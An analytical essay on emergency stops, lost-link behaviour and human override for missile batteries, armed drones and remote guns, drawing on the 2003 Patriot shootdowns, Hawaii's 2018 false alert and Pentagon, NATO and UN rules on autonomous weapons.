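Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk that night. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays a summary of the official investigation. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also classified the jet's track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made people at both batteries and the command centre more confident that they were tracking a missile.

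Other details come from *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relied partly on unnamed Army sources. Riggs had accompanied the second battery before the shootdown and seen its radar show missiles that did not exist. According to his sources, the symbol that night looked more credible than earlier false ones because several batteries were tracking it and the system showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery.

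An officer at the command centre ordered the battery to ready its launchers, and two missiles launched automatically. The crew could have pressed one more control to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone did.

Accounts differ on what the officer ordered. According to the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted the launchers ready, and Riggs describes an order that "cocked the gun". Hawley's version is more convincing because his research team had read documents from the official inquiries, and it matches what Riggs's sources said ten months before the summary appeared. The public summary was brief and could easily have misreported an order to ready the launchers, which led to a launch, as an order to fire.

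The two accounts also differ on what produced the track. According to the summary, the crews mistook the jet itself for a missile, while Hawley attributes the track to radar interference. The brake failed in the same way in both accounts.

### A brake that fired when released

Standby was a poor emergency stop mainly because releasing it could fire the weapon. In automatic mode, the system could engage the track without further permission once a launcher was ready. ISO's rule that a reset must not start the machine forbids this arrangement in a factory. A battery built to that rule would have brought its launchers to ready and then waited for a separate command to fire.

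Crews also needed the same control for ordinary preparation. They bring launchers to ready when they expect an attack, which is also when the computer is most likely to have a target, so the officer could not prepare the launchers without removing the last obstacle to firing. A separate switch for permission to fire would have solved this. Alternatively, the system could have changed to semi-automatic mode whenever the launchers left standby. The crew might still have approved the launch, given how sure they were, but they would have had a moment to look at the speed.

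The order "Bring your launchers to ready" was harmless in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it was an order to fire. The officer gave it from the command centre, while the mode was set at the batteries. A warning beside the launcher status, such as "will fire at track 12 when ready", would have shown him the consequence without his having to remember the mode.

The crew's remaining option was to abort the missiles in flight, but to do that they had to realise their mistake. Hawley doubts they knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Riggs says that their radar showed a few seconds later that the target had been destroyed, and that they were euphoric.

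Two later decisions suggest how much a pause could help. About 100 miles further south, another battery saw the second F/A-18's track change from unknown to missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its radar at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. Both crews prevented a launch by doing nothing, which works only if the system doesn't fire by default.

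### When stopping is dangerous

Under ISO's standard, nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing an emergency stop. This is reasonable for a machine such as a saw, which has a safe state because it causes no further harm once stopped. Stopping a missile battery keeps it from firing at friendly aircraft, but also lets incoming missiles through. The standard excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, which may include a battery under attack.

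After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force began to require its own approval for each Patriot engagement, which in effect stopped every Patriot. Trench Art's blog article *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* adds that commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes.

Asking for approval left little time to intercept a missile. Bertuccelli gives an Iraqi Al Samoud missile a flight time of three to four minutes and estimates that Patriot's engagement sequence takes 50 to 100 seconds. Even if the radar detected the missile at launch, 80 to 190 seconds would remain for the request, the answer and the interceptor's flight. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place.

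No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but it could have done a lot earlier in the war. If commanders had switched off every Patriot for the first 30 days, the batteries would not have killed three airmen, but nine ballistic missiles would have continued towards the areas that Patriot was defending. Switching the batteries off would have saved lives overall only if those nine missiles had killed fewer than three people in total. According to Riggs, Army commanders credited the first interception over Kuwait with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Some of the missiles might have landed in empty desert, but a commander could hardly have relied on that.

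Some of a battery's states may still be less dangerous than others. Its crew could suspend engagements against supposed anti-radiation missiles while continuing to defend against ballistic ones. That would have spared the Tornado but not the F/A-18, because the system had labelled the F/A-18's track as a ballistic missile. If another battery covers the same area, it could take over before the first one stops. The crew could also switch to semi-automatic mode and keep the radar on to resume quickly. Cutting the power is usually worse, since the crew would lose the radar picture they need to decide when to restart.

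The right choice depends on what is in the sky and which other defences are available. Crews should make that choice before an attack and assign it to a single control, because they will have no time to compare options when they need to stop.

### Accidental stops and second steps

If leaning on an override button can set it off, someone may switch off a weapons battery by accident. ISO requires designers to prevent this, preferably by placing the button away from busy areas rather than covering it. A cover slows down people who need the stop, and European Commission guidance warns that a split-second reaction may be crucial. According to IDEC, some machinery could not have a protective collar around the button before the ISO standard was revised in 2015.

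The standard emergency stop button is red on a yellow background, preferably without text. IDEC explains that people may hesitate over words they can't read, and that even readable text may take longer to recognise than the colours. An operator's screen should likewise keep the stop button in one place, where she can reach it without opening a menu.

Missile firing switches have sometimes had covers. On American Nike batteries during the Cold War, a captain lifted a red cover before operating the switch. Such a cover makes firing slower but does not delay stopping.

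The harm from an accidental stop depends on how fast the crew can undo it. If someone knocks the button once a year and the crew takes two minutes to reset it, the battery is off for two of the year's 525,600 minutes. A cover that takes one second to lift takes up a twentieth of a 20-second veto window every time someone needs the button. This favours an uncovered button, although accidental presses may be more likely during an attack, when people are hurrying and two minutes matter most.

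An abort or destruct command needs more protection because nobody can bring the missile back. Requiring a second action for it is reasonable, as long as the crew also has a simpler stop that takes one action and can be reversed.

Requiring a second action to confirm the first mostly protects against slips, such as pressing the wrong button. It does little for an operator who has misunderstood the situation, because they will probably confirm what they meant to do.

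### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, during a drill, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones and broadcasters across the state. The warning said "This is not a drill". The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, later investigated the incident.

A recorded message for the drill included the word "exercise" several times, but also the sentence "This is not a drill". The employee said he heard only that sentence and believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert from a menu that also contained the test version. When the software displayed a confirmation prompt, he clicked yes.

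The agency learned of the mistake within minutes and cancelled the alert five minutes after sending it. But the cancellation only prevented further transmissions. The agency needed a second message to tell people who had already received the warning that no missile was coming, and it had not prepared one. Staff had to write it and consult federal officials about which type of alert they could use. The correction reached phones 38 minutes after the warning.

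The cancel command worked as designed, but it left people sheltering from a missile that did not exist. Similarly, when one unit in a sensor network shares a false track, deleting the track at its source may not correct it at a battery that has already received it. The network needs a prepared retraction that reaches every recipient and removes the track from their engagement plans.

Hawaii afterwards wrote a correction message for future false alerts and began requiring two people to send an alert. A second person is a better safeguard than a second click, but only if that person independently checks whether the attack is real. Several people were involved in the F/A-18 case, but their reports reinforced the same mistake.

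### The gun at Lohatla

People must also be able to reach the stop control. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control and killed nine soldiers. According to early press reports, an officer tried to stop the gun but could not, and its computer may have been at fault. The defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure. The accident is therefore weak evidence that software is dangerous, but the problem of reaching the controls is the same whether the fault is in the software or the mechanism.

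The ISO standard, as quoted by IDEC, requires an emergency stop that the operator and others who may need it can reach directly and use without danger. A control on the gun doesn't meet this requirement when the gun is swinging and firing. A better place for the control would be a protected position behind the gun line with a view of all the guns. The control would have a separate connection to each firing circuit.

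Even a button in the right place may be pressed too late. A gun of this type fires about 18 rounds a second from its two barrels, so if a safety officer takes one second to understand what is happening and press the button, the gun has already fired about 18 rounds. A mechanical barrier that keeps the barrels from turning towards people would protect them from the first round, as long as it holds. This illustrates why ISO does not accept an emergency stop as a replacement for other safeguards.

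### Testing the stop and the release

An emergency stop may go unused for years, so a fault can remain hidden until someone needs it. According to IDEC, ISO requires the control parts of a stop to reach at least performance level c or safety integrity level 1, two standard grades of reliability. Level c allows up to three dangerous failures in a million hours, or about one in 38 years of continuous operation. At that rate, fifty drones running continuously, each with its own stop, would together average more than one such failure a year.

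With yearly tests, all fifty stops would be working at a randomly chosen moment only 56 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for monthly tests. These figures assume that nobody notices a failure until the next test, when technicians check every stop and repair any that have failed. They also assume that the stops fail independently, but a software update could disable the command on every drone at once. Technicians should therefore also test after each update, before the whole group uses it.

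A test of an emergency override must include everything between the button and the part the button is meant to stop. If a technician presses the button and checks only that a light comes on, the test doesn't show whether that part would stop. On a launcher without a missile, the technician can measure whether the firing circuit has opened. A complete test of an in-flight abort may use up a missile, so crews have to practise aborts mainly in simulation.

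Simulation has to include the errors that would make a crew use the override. In Kuwait in 2003, the contractor's trainer could not get Patriot to reproduce the false missile tracks that Riggs saw on its screens, so crews could not practise rejecting them. The battalion's data recorders were also not working. ISO would have a crew find out what went wrong after a stop before they reset the system, but without a recording they may be unable to.

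Testers should also check what happens when the crew releases the stop. Patriot's standby setting would have passed any test of whether it kept missiles on their launchers. To find the fault, testers would have needed to put the battery in automatic mode with its missiles disconnected, give it a simulated target, and return the launchers from standby to ready.

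## What happens when the stop command cannot get through

The stop button on a factory saw is wired to the motor, but someone supervising a drone usually has only a radio link, which distance, hills, a flat battery or an enemy jammer can break. The drone then receives nothing, whether its operator wants it to continue or is pressing the stop button. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it will do when no messages arrive.

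### Five rules for silence

A remote system that loses contact can stop, return to base, hold and wait, continue with its last order, or act alone.

| Rule | Sensor | Armed drone | Defensive gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Leaves a gap in the record | Lands or crashes where it is, perhaps among civilians or in enemy hands | Ceases fire and exposes whatever it was protecting |
| Return | Possible only if it can move | Saves the drone but abandons the mission | Impossible for a fixed gun |
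| Hold | Stores its data until the link comes back | Circles until its battery runs low | Tracks targets without firing |
| Continue the last order | Records as before | Attacks the chosen target, even if civilians have since arrived | Finishes the current engagement, then ceases fire |
| Act alone | Decides for itself where to look | Chooses targets that nobody can veto | Fires at everything that meets its criteria |

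A sensor that loses contact with its operator should nearly always keep recording, because recording harms nobody, as long as the operator's screen marks it as "unknown" rather than "all clear".

A drone needs to know where it is to fly home, and an enemy who jams its radio link may also be jamming satellite navigation. Holding makes sense if the link is likely to come back within minutes. Designers can combine these rules, for example by switching the weapon off immediately, holding for one minute and then flying home.

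Any rule for what a defensive gun does when it loses its link can lead to deaths. If the link fails at random for five minutes a day, a gun that stops firing whenever this happens is out of action only 0.35 percent of the time. But an enemy will jam the link during an attack, when the gun is most needed. A gun that acts alone when the link fails keeps firing through the jamming, and nobody can stop it if a friendly aircraft approaches. The better choice depends on the air traffic, as it did for the Patriot missile system in 2003. Where possible, it is simpler to put the operator close enough to the gun to use a cable, as on a warship.

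### A permission that runs out

A designer can let a weapon run until it receives a stop command, or let it run only while it keeps receiving permission, so that it stops if the messages stop arriving. Some trains work the second way and brake if the driver releases a pedal.

A stop command works quickly over a good link but cannot reach the weapon if the link is dead. A renewable permission can stop the weapon even then, because it expires unless renewed, but the weapon may keep operating until the last permission runs out. The weapon will also stop needlessly whenever a poor link prevents renewal for too long.

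Suppose a station sends a drone one permission a second, and the drone stops when *k* of them in a row fail to arrive. If each message has a chance *q* of getting lost, the expected number of needless stops is

3,600 × (1 − *q*) × *q*^*k* per hour.

The table assumes a drone flying at 15 metres a second that resumes as soon as a message gets through.

| Permission lasts | Distance flown after the last permission | Needless stops if 10% of messages are lost | Needless stops if 50% are lost |
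|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 30 m | 32 an hour | 450 an hour |
| 5 s | 75 m | one in 31 hours | 56 an hour |
| 10 s | 150 m | one in 350 years | one in 34 minutes |
| 20 s | 300 m | practically never | one in 24 days |

A five-second limit is long enough on the good link, but on the poor link it stops the drone about once a minute. If an operator had to spend 12 seconds restarting it each time, one drone would take up about ten minutes of every hour, and six would take up almost all of her time.

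Real links often lose many messages in a row, as when a drone passes behind a hill. Suppose this happens six times an hour, and the gaps vary randomly around an average of ten seconds. In the usual model of such gaps, the share that last longer than *T* seconds is *e*^(−*T*/10). A 20-second permission causes about one needless stop every 74 minutes, and a 60-second permission about one every 67 hours. But at 15 metres a second, a drone with a 60-second permission can fly 900 metres with nobody able to stop it.

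A gun that fires 18 rounds a second could fire 90 rounds even if its permission to fire expires after five seconds. Its designers should therefore keep the stop command as well, to end the firing sooner when the link works, and rely on the expiring permission when it doesn't.

If the station's software sends the renewals automatically, they show that the link works but not that anyone is watching. If the operator had to renew each drone's permission herself every five minutes, the renewals would be better evidence that she is watching. But renewing fifty drones at two seconds each would take a third of her time, and she might soon press the button without looking.

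### Wireless controls in factories

Wireless controls for cranes and other machines already have two kinds of stop. The standard for these controls, IEC 62745, distinguishes an active stop, which the operator's station transmits, from a passive stop, which occurs when the machine receives no valid signal, for example because the operator has walked out of range or the battery has died.

The station can send "neutral" messages, which contain no hazardous command, to keep a machine available without moving it. After a lost link is restored, the machine will not obey a hazardous command until it has received a neutral message and the operator has taken a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again. This prevents a lever that someone was holding when the link failed from starting the machine when the link returns. Patriot's launchers lacked this protection in 2003.

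The standard also limits how often a receiver may accept a corrupted message as genuine. One way to comply is to keep this chance below one in 100 million per message when interference flips one bit in a thousand. Safety functions face a further limit, because undetected errors may use up only 1 percent of the function's permitted rate of dangerous failures. The expected number of errors per hour is

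Λ = *R* × *ν* × *b*,

where *R* is the chance of an undetected error per message, *ν* (nu) the number of safety messages an hour and *b* the number of receivers listening.

If fifty drones each listen to one message a second, and their stop function must meet performance level c (at most three dangerous failures in a million hours), *R* must be below one in six trillion. For a single drone, the limit would be one in 120 billion, because there would be fewer chances for an error. Each bit added to a good check code roughly halves *R*, so messages for the whole group need about six more check bits than messages for one drone. Protecting a stop command from random noise is therefore easy, but check bits offer no protection against someone who deliberately composes a valid message.

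The draft second edition of IEC's standard for wireless machine controls, on which voting closed in February 2026, would require every safety-related wireless control to have an automatic stop. It would also require a structure that tolerates a fault, and set the same minimum reliability for each safety function as ISO sets for emergency stops. The draft notes that a wireless emergency stop can't be a machine's only one. A drone in the air would therefore also need an expiring permission or some other onboard device.

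### Ending a flight on a test range

American test ranges have a stricter standard for stopping missiles and uncrewed aircraft that go off course. The Range Commanders Council's *319 25 FTS Commonality*, from June 2025, sets common rules for flight termination systems. These systems may cut the engine, break up a rocket or set an aircraft's control surfaces so that the aircraft can't glide. Termination must be irrevocable, and the debris must not endanger protected areas.

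The system must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 complete tests without a failure. The ranges don't require this, and accept the requirement as met if the builder follows the design rules, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight. The 0.999 figure is therefore mainly a judgement about engineering practice, and doesn't measure how well the system would work against an enemy.

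The Range Commanders Council requires that no single fault disable the termination system or set it off in a way that creates an unacceptable safety risk. Builders generally meet this rule with two separate sets of equipment, each with its own power source, cables and connectors, as far apart on the vehicle as possible. A fault that could end a flight needlessly may be acceptable if it would endanger nobody and the vehicle's owner formally accepts the risk to the mission, which means the council treats a failure to stop as worse than an unnecessary stop.

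The range's rules for lost contact depend on how the aircraft is controlled. A remotely piloted aircraft with no autopilot must become unstable when it loses its control link and come down inside an area the range has cleared of people. An aircraft that flies itself must have a dedicated termination link and must stay within the cleared area if that link is lost. Where an autopilot could hold the aircraft steady after contact is lost, the range calls for a separate termination link that the ordinary controls cannot override.

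Range safety staff normally operate the termination consoles, rather than the team whose vehicle is flying. This keeps the decision away from people who badly want the test to succeed. An army could give the stop control to someone who isn't responsible for hitting the target.

Programming a drone to crash when it loses its link is acceptable on a range because people have been moved out of the way. Nobody does that for an enemy town, so an armed drone that loses its link there may have no safe state.

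### What the Pentagon asks for

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons has no separate rule for lost communications. Its closest requirement is that a weapon complete engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing, so a weapon that has lost its link must end the engagement.

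This works like a permission that expires, although the directive doesn't specify how soon. A weapon that loses contact may continue as long as it stays within the intended limits. How much the rule restrains the weapon therefore depends on how tightly someone set those limits, and the directive would allow both a one-minute attack on a known vehicle and a much longer search.

The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Under the directive, this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. Designers may therefore build a weapon that continues operating after it loses its link. However, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, so it may not choose a new target after losing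 its link.

Another of the directive's principles is that the department should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. If a weapon will operate beyond radio contact, its designers have to build in that ability before it leaves.

### Finishing the attack without a link

Jamming affects an attack drone most near its target. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance in open air, so if a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from an equally powerful jammer, the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong as the operator's. Hills and buildings may also block the operator's signal as the drone descends. A drone that stops or returns whenever it loses contact will therefore often fail just before it arrives.

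Designers can avoid this by letting software steer the last part of the flight. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine, where software mostly helps with final guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance rather than choosing targets by itself.

Losses among drone operators are a reason to move them farther from the front. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week to an elite Russian drone unit. Ukraine's defence minister wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the eventual aim. Moving operators back protects them but can make their drones depend on longer links with more relays, any of which can fail.

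Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres a second loses its link one kilometre from the vehicle its operator chose. It will take 33 seconds to reach the vehicle, and nobody can call it off during that time. An artillery shell can take as long to land and nobody can recall it either, so losing the override for half a minute is not in itself a new kind of risk. Unlike the shell, however, the drone has software that may lose the vehicle behind smoke and lock on to another one.

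A permission that lasts 40 seconds after the last contact would let this drone finish its attack but leave it little time to look for a new target. The drone should also abandon the attack if it loses the original target. A ten-second permission would be safer for anyone nearby, but the attack would fail wherever the enemy had a jammer. Commanders who have seen many attacks fail that way will want the longer period, or perhaps no limit.

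Some drones in Ukraine are controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. The operator can see the video feed and override the drone throughout the flight, as long as the cable doesn't snag or break.

### An enemy can also press stop

A stop command would be valuable to an enemy. If a weapon runs until it receives one, an enemy who wants to stop it has to forge the command. If the weapon needs renewed permission to keep running, the enemy only has to jam the link. An enemy may instead want the weapon to carry on, perhaps because it is heading toward its own side. Jamming is then enough to block a stop command, but the enemy would have to forge renewals to keep an expiring permission alive.

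Designers can make forgery difficult by requiring a secret code. They also have to prevent an enemy from recording a genuine command and sending it again later, for example by making each command valid only once. IEC's draft grades wireless controls by how well they resist jamming and such replay. But stricter checks can make a weapon reject a genuine stop, perhaps because its clock has drifted or an operator has last week's codes. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger proof for an order to fire than for an order to stop. This is less clear for a battery under missile attack, where a forged stop could kill as many people as a forged order to fire.

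### Destroying a nuclear missile after launch

The same dilemma has kept destruct receivers off nuclear missiles. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that a range safety officer could destroy a missile on a test flight, but nobody could destroy an armed missile launched by accident or without authorisation. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that after such an accident, the country responsible would try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel found no sign that the American government had ever studied how to do this.

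In Frankel's proposal, radars or satellites would detect the launch, and a control centre would find out whether anyone had authorised it. If nobody had, the centre would send a coded signal through satellites to destroy the missile, and tell the target country where to look to confirm the destruction. Frankel rejected the cheaper option of quietly disarming the warhead, because a country that saw a missile coming might retaliate unless it could see that the danger was over.

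The code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, with an identical copy inside the missile. There are about 4.3 billion such strings, so if the receiver accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code. An enemy would be more likely to succeed by stealing the codes, so Frankel proposed changing them regularly, storing them in several places and splitting some between centres.

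Frankel also proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. Once commanders had irreversibly decided to launch, they could send this "disable code" to make stolen destruct codes worthless. This would remove much of the risk to an authorised launch, but the disable code would also have to be kept secret, because someone who launched a missile without authority could use it to prevent anyone from destroying the missile. He suggested keeping the disable codes higher in the chain of command than the launch codes and, at lower levels, having different people control launch and destruction.

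The Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, had long opposed devices for recalling or destroying a weapon in flight. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an article on a company website, quotes the writer Eric Schlosser as saying that the command feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all its missiles in flight. The article also reports that General Thomas Power, a former head of the command, objected that any such device would let people with inside knowledge turn the weapon into a dud.

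Frankel's separate codes are a reasonable answer to the fear of losing every missile at once, since stealing one code would endanger only one missile. But all the receivers could still share a design flaw. Frankel reported that McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, thought a president would want to hear that there was no risk, and admitted that the threat of espionage made this impossible to guarantee. Retired submarine commanders told him they worried that a destruct system would add complexity and be unreliable, but they still preferred it to locks that would stop them from launching without a code.

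A recall could also make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel wrote that a president with a destruct system could launch on warning of an attack and then have about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was real. He thought this might strengthen deterrence, and that it was unrealistic to expect a leader to use the system to "play chicken". But the other country would see real missiles approaching and could not know that anyone meant to destroy them. If the original warning was false, like the one Stanislav Petrov received in 1983, the other country might launch its own missiles before the recall. The proposal is much more convincing as a way to stop a single unauthorised missile than as a reason to launch sooner.

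### The fence around Gaza

A link can also fail because someone destroys equipment that many systems share. On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked cameras, communications towers and remotely operated machine guns along the fence around Gaza as its fighters crossed into Israel. According to press reports in the following days, soldiers in distant control rooms lost their camera feeds and the use of their guns. This was another common-cause failure, because many posts sent their signals through the same few towers.

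This kind of gun needs a command from its operator to fire, so without a link it is useless even if it is undamaged. If the guns had been able to act alone, the undamaged ones would have kept firing, but they would also have fired at anyone fleeing near the fence.

Losing contact with many sensors at once can itself serve as a warning. If 200 sensors each lose their link at random once a month, three will go silent within the same ten minutes only about once a year. If forty do, the control room should treat it as an attack and send people to look.

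Attackers also overran the base at Nahal Oz, where many of the soldiers watching the cameras worked. A second communications route would therefore help only if it avoided the same towers and also led to a different control room.

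## What law and military policy require

Law and military policy mostly leave it to the designer of a remotely operated gun to decide what the gun does when its link fails, how its crew can stop it, and how many such guns one person may watch. The existing rules are mainly general duties, such as giving operators clear feedback, and engineers have to work out what to build to meet them.

### A duty to call off an attack

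One duty in the law of war comes close to requiring an override. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires the people carrying out an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. They must also do everything feasible beforehand to verify what they are attacking.

Neither duty requires a weapon to have a stop control. An artillery crew does not break the law merely because it can't recall a shell, and if nobody is watching a drone, its mistake may never become apparent. For a designer, the duty to verify is probably the stricter of the two, because a commander who can't call a weapon back has more reason to be sure of the target before sending it.

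These duties protect civilians, such as airline passengers. They do little to protect the crew of a friendly fighter, because the law of war has few rules about an army firing on its own side by mistake. The airmen who flew past Patriot batteries in 2003 had to depend on military policy instead.

### The directive doesn't require a human in the loop

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though people often read it that way, and the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in it. A weapon that has passed testing, and often a senior review, may select and attack targets without further input once someone has switched it on. The commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where,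 when and against what to use it.

Officials have added to the confusion. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. According to NDTV, the official also said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That may be true of the software the official had in mind, but Patriot and Phalanx can both engage targets by themselves, whether or not they count as AI. The targeting doctrine Bloomberg was asking about says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

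The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in September 2026. In July, Tan (2026) was still arguing for an update to the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new edition by late November, although it could have finished one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to what the Pentagon requires.

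### What an engineer would have to build

Several of the directive's requirements concern the operator's controls and displays. The second column below gives one way to meet each requirement.

| Requirement | What an engineer could build | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An interface that trained operators readily understand, for example because it shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's | A line beside each track, such as "will fire in 20 seconds unless stopped" | How many trained operators may misread it |
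| Transparent feedback on the system's status | A warning when IFF is faulty or a drone hasn't carried out a stop | How soon the warning must appear |
| Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Separate controls for preparing a launcher and for letting it fire | How fast a function must stop, and how reliably |
| Checks that later changes haven't weakened critical safety features | A test of the whole stop function after each software update | Which features are critical |
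| For weapons that need senior review, reprogramming fast enough to correct unintended behaviour | Classification criteria that technicians can narrow within hours | How fast is fast enough |

The officer near Karbala lacked what the first requirement calls for when he ordered launchers to ready in 2003 without realising that they would fire. The crew of USS Gettysburg lacked what the second calls for in December 2024, when they didn't know that their IFF was faulty. The directive had been in force for almost two years by then, but it had not ensured that the crew received a warning.

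The armed services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement, and review that training periodically. The directive doesn't specify how long the training must last or what a crew must be able to do afterwards, so a service could certify a crew that has passed only the rote drills the Army criticised after 2003.

### Defences that skip the senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved.

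Supervised defences are exempt from this review if they attack only materiel (equipment rather than people) and are meant for local defence against sudden or massed attacks. They may protect bases and vehicles with people in or on them, as well as deployed drones and uncrewed ships. An aircraft probably counts as materiel even with a crew aboard, so the restriction offers little protection to a pilot. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some jammers, are also exempt.

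The exemption covers only the senior review. An exempt defence still needs testing, a legal review, trained operators and an interface that meets the directive's requirements. When there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons, but the waiver doesn't cover the interface rules.

Under the directive, a defence qualifies as supervised only if its operators can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is the closest the directive comes to setting a minimum veto window. In the earlier example of a missile approaching at 1,000 metres a second, the crew had no time to veto the launch. Such a defence would qualify only if the crew could still prevent unacceptable damage after launch, for example by aborting the interceptor in flight. The directive doesn't specify how much damage is unacceptable, so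 officials could disagree about whether one wrongly destroyed aircraft is too much.

The exemption also depends on how commanders intend to use the weapon. It clearly covers a battery in automatic mode during a missile attack. If the battery stays in that mode for weeks beside a busy friendly airfield, a lawyer could argue either that it is still waiting for the kind of attack the exemption describes or that its situation has changed. The directive requires approval for any use outside the exemption, but it doesn't specify how unlikely an attack must become before the exemption no longer applies.

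The Pentagon has shortened other reviews for defences against drones. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a memo on 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The department says the memo doesn't alter the rules for operating these weapons. Some details may have changed, because Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy.

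Speed is reasonable when drones are already attacking bases, and commanders gain little from repeating the same test at every base. But a gun that is safe in an empty desert may be dangerous beside a civilian airport. For a supervised defence exempt from the senior review, the legal and safety reviews are among the few remaining checks from outside the unit. They may miss this danger if reviewers do not treat heavier air traffic as a material change.

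### Switching off a system that misbehaves

The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive repeats, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. A similar principle that NATO adopted in 2021 requires the ability to take steps when a system behaves in unintended ways, and gives disengagement and deactivation as examples. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, gives the same examples. The declaration, which isn't legally binding, also says that states should train people well enough to reduce automation bias.

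The Pentagon's wording requires engineers to provide a way to disengage the system or turn it off. NATO's wording also allows other responses, such as restricting the system to certain targets. I think NATO's looser wording is slightly better for air defence, because shutting down a battery under attack can kill more people than it saves. But it also makes it easier for a manufacturer to leave out the off switch.

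All three principles depend on somebody recognising unintended behaviour. Patriot's software was working as designed when it mislabelled the Tornado in 2003, so a monitor that looked for departures from the design would have found none. Elsewhere, the directive uses a more useful term, "unintended engagement", which covers the use of force against anything that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. To detect an unintended engagement, a system needs outside information, such as a list of friendly aircraft due to pass.

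### What the UN experts agreed

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

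According to a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software, the chair explained hours before the adoption that whether a system counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. On this reading, Patriot would seem to count as autonomous even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode. The Pentagon's directive has a similar effect, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes can't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

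Like the directive, the chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a type of target, so the description covers a system that finds individual targets of a given type by itself.

Networks are harder to classify. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the same group of experts, still used the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. The adopted version refers to components "operating together". The chair considered the meaning unchanged, but EJIL: Talk! argues that the new phrase is looser and could include a sensor just because its data might reach a weapon. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody designed as part of a weapon. If a weapon's components can change between engagements, its designers also have to ensure that a stop command reaches whichever ones are involved.

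### Provisions that disappeared

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts' text affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control. It also restricts weapons that can't comply. The final version omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

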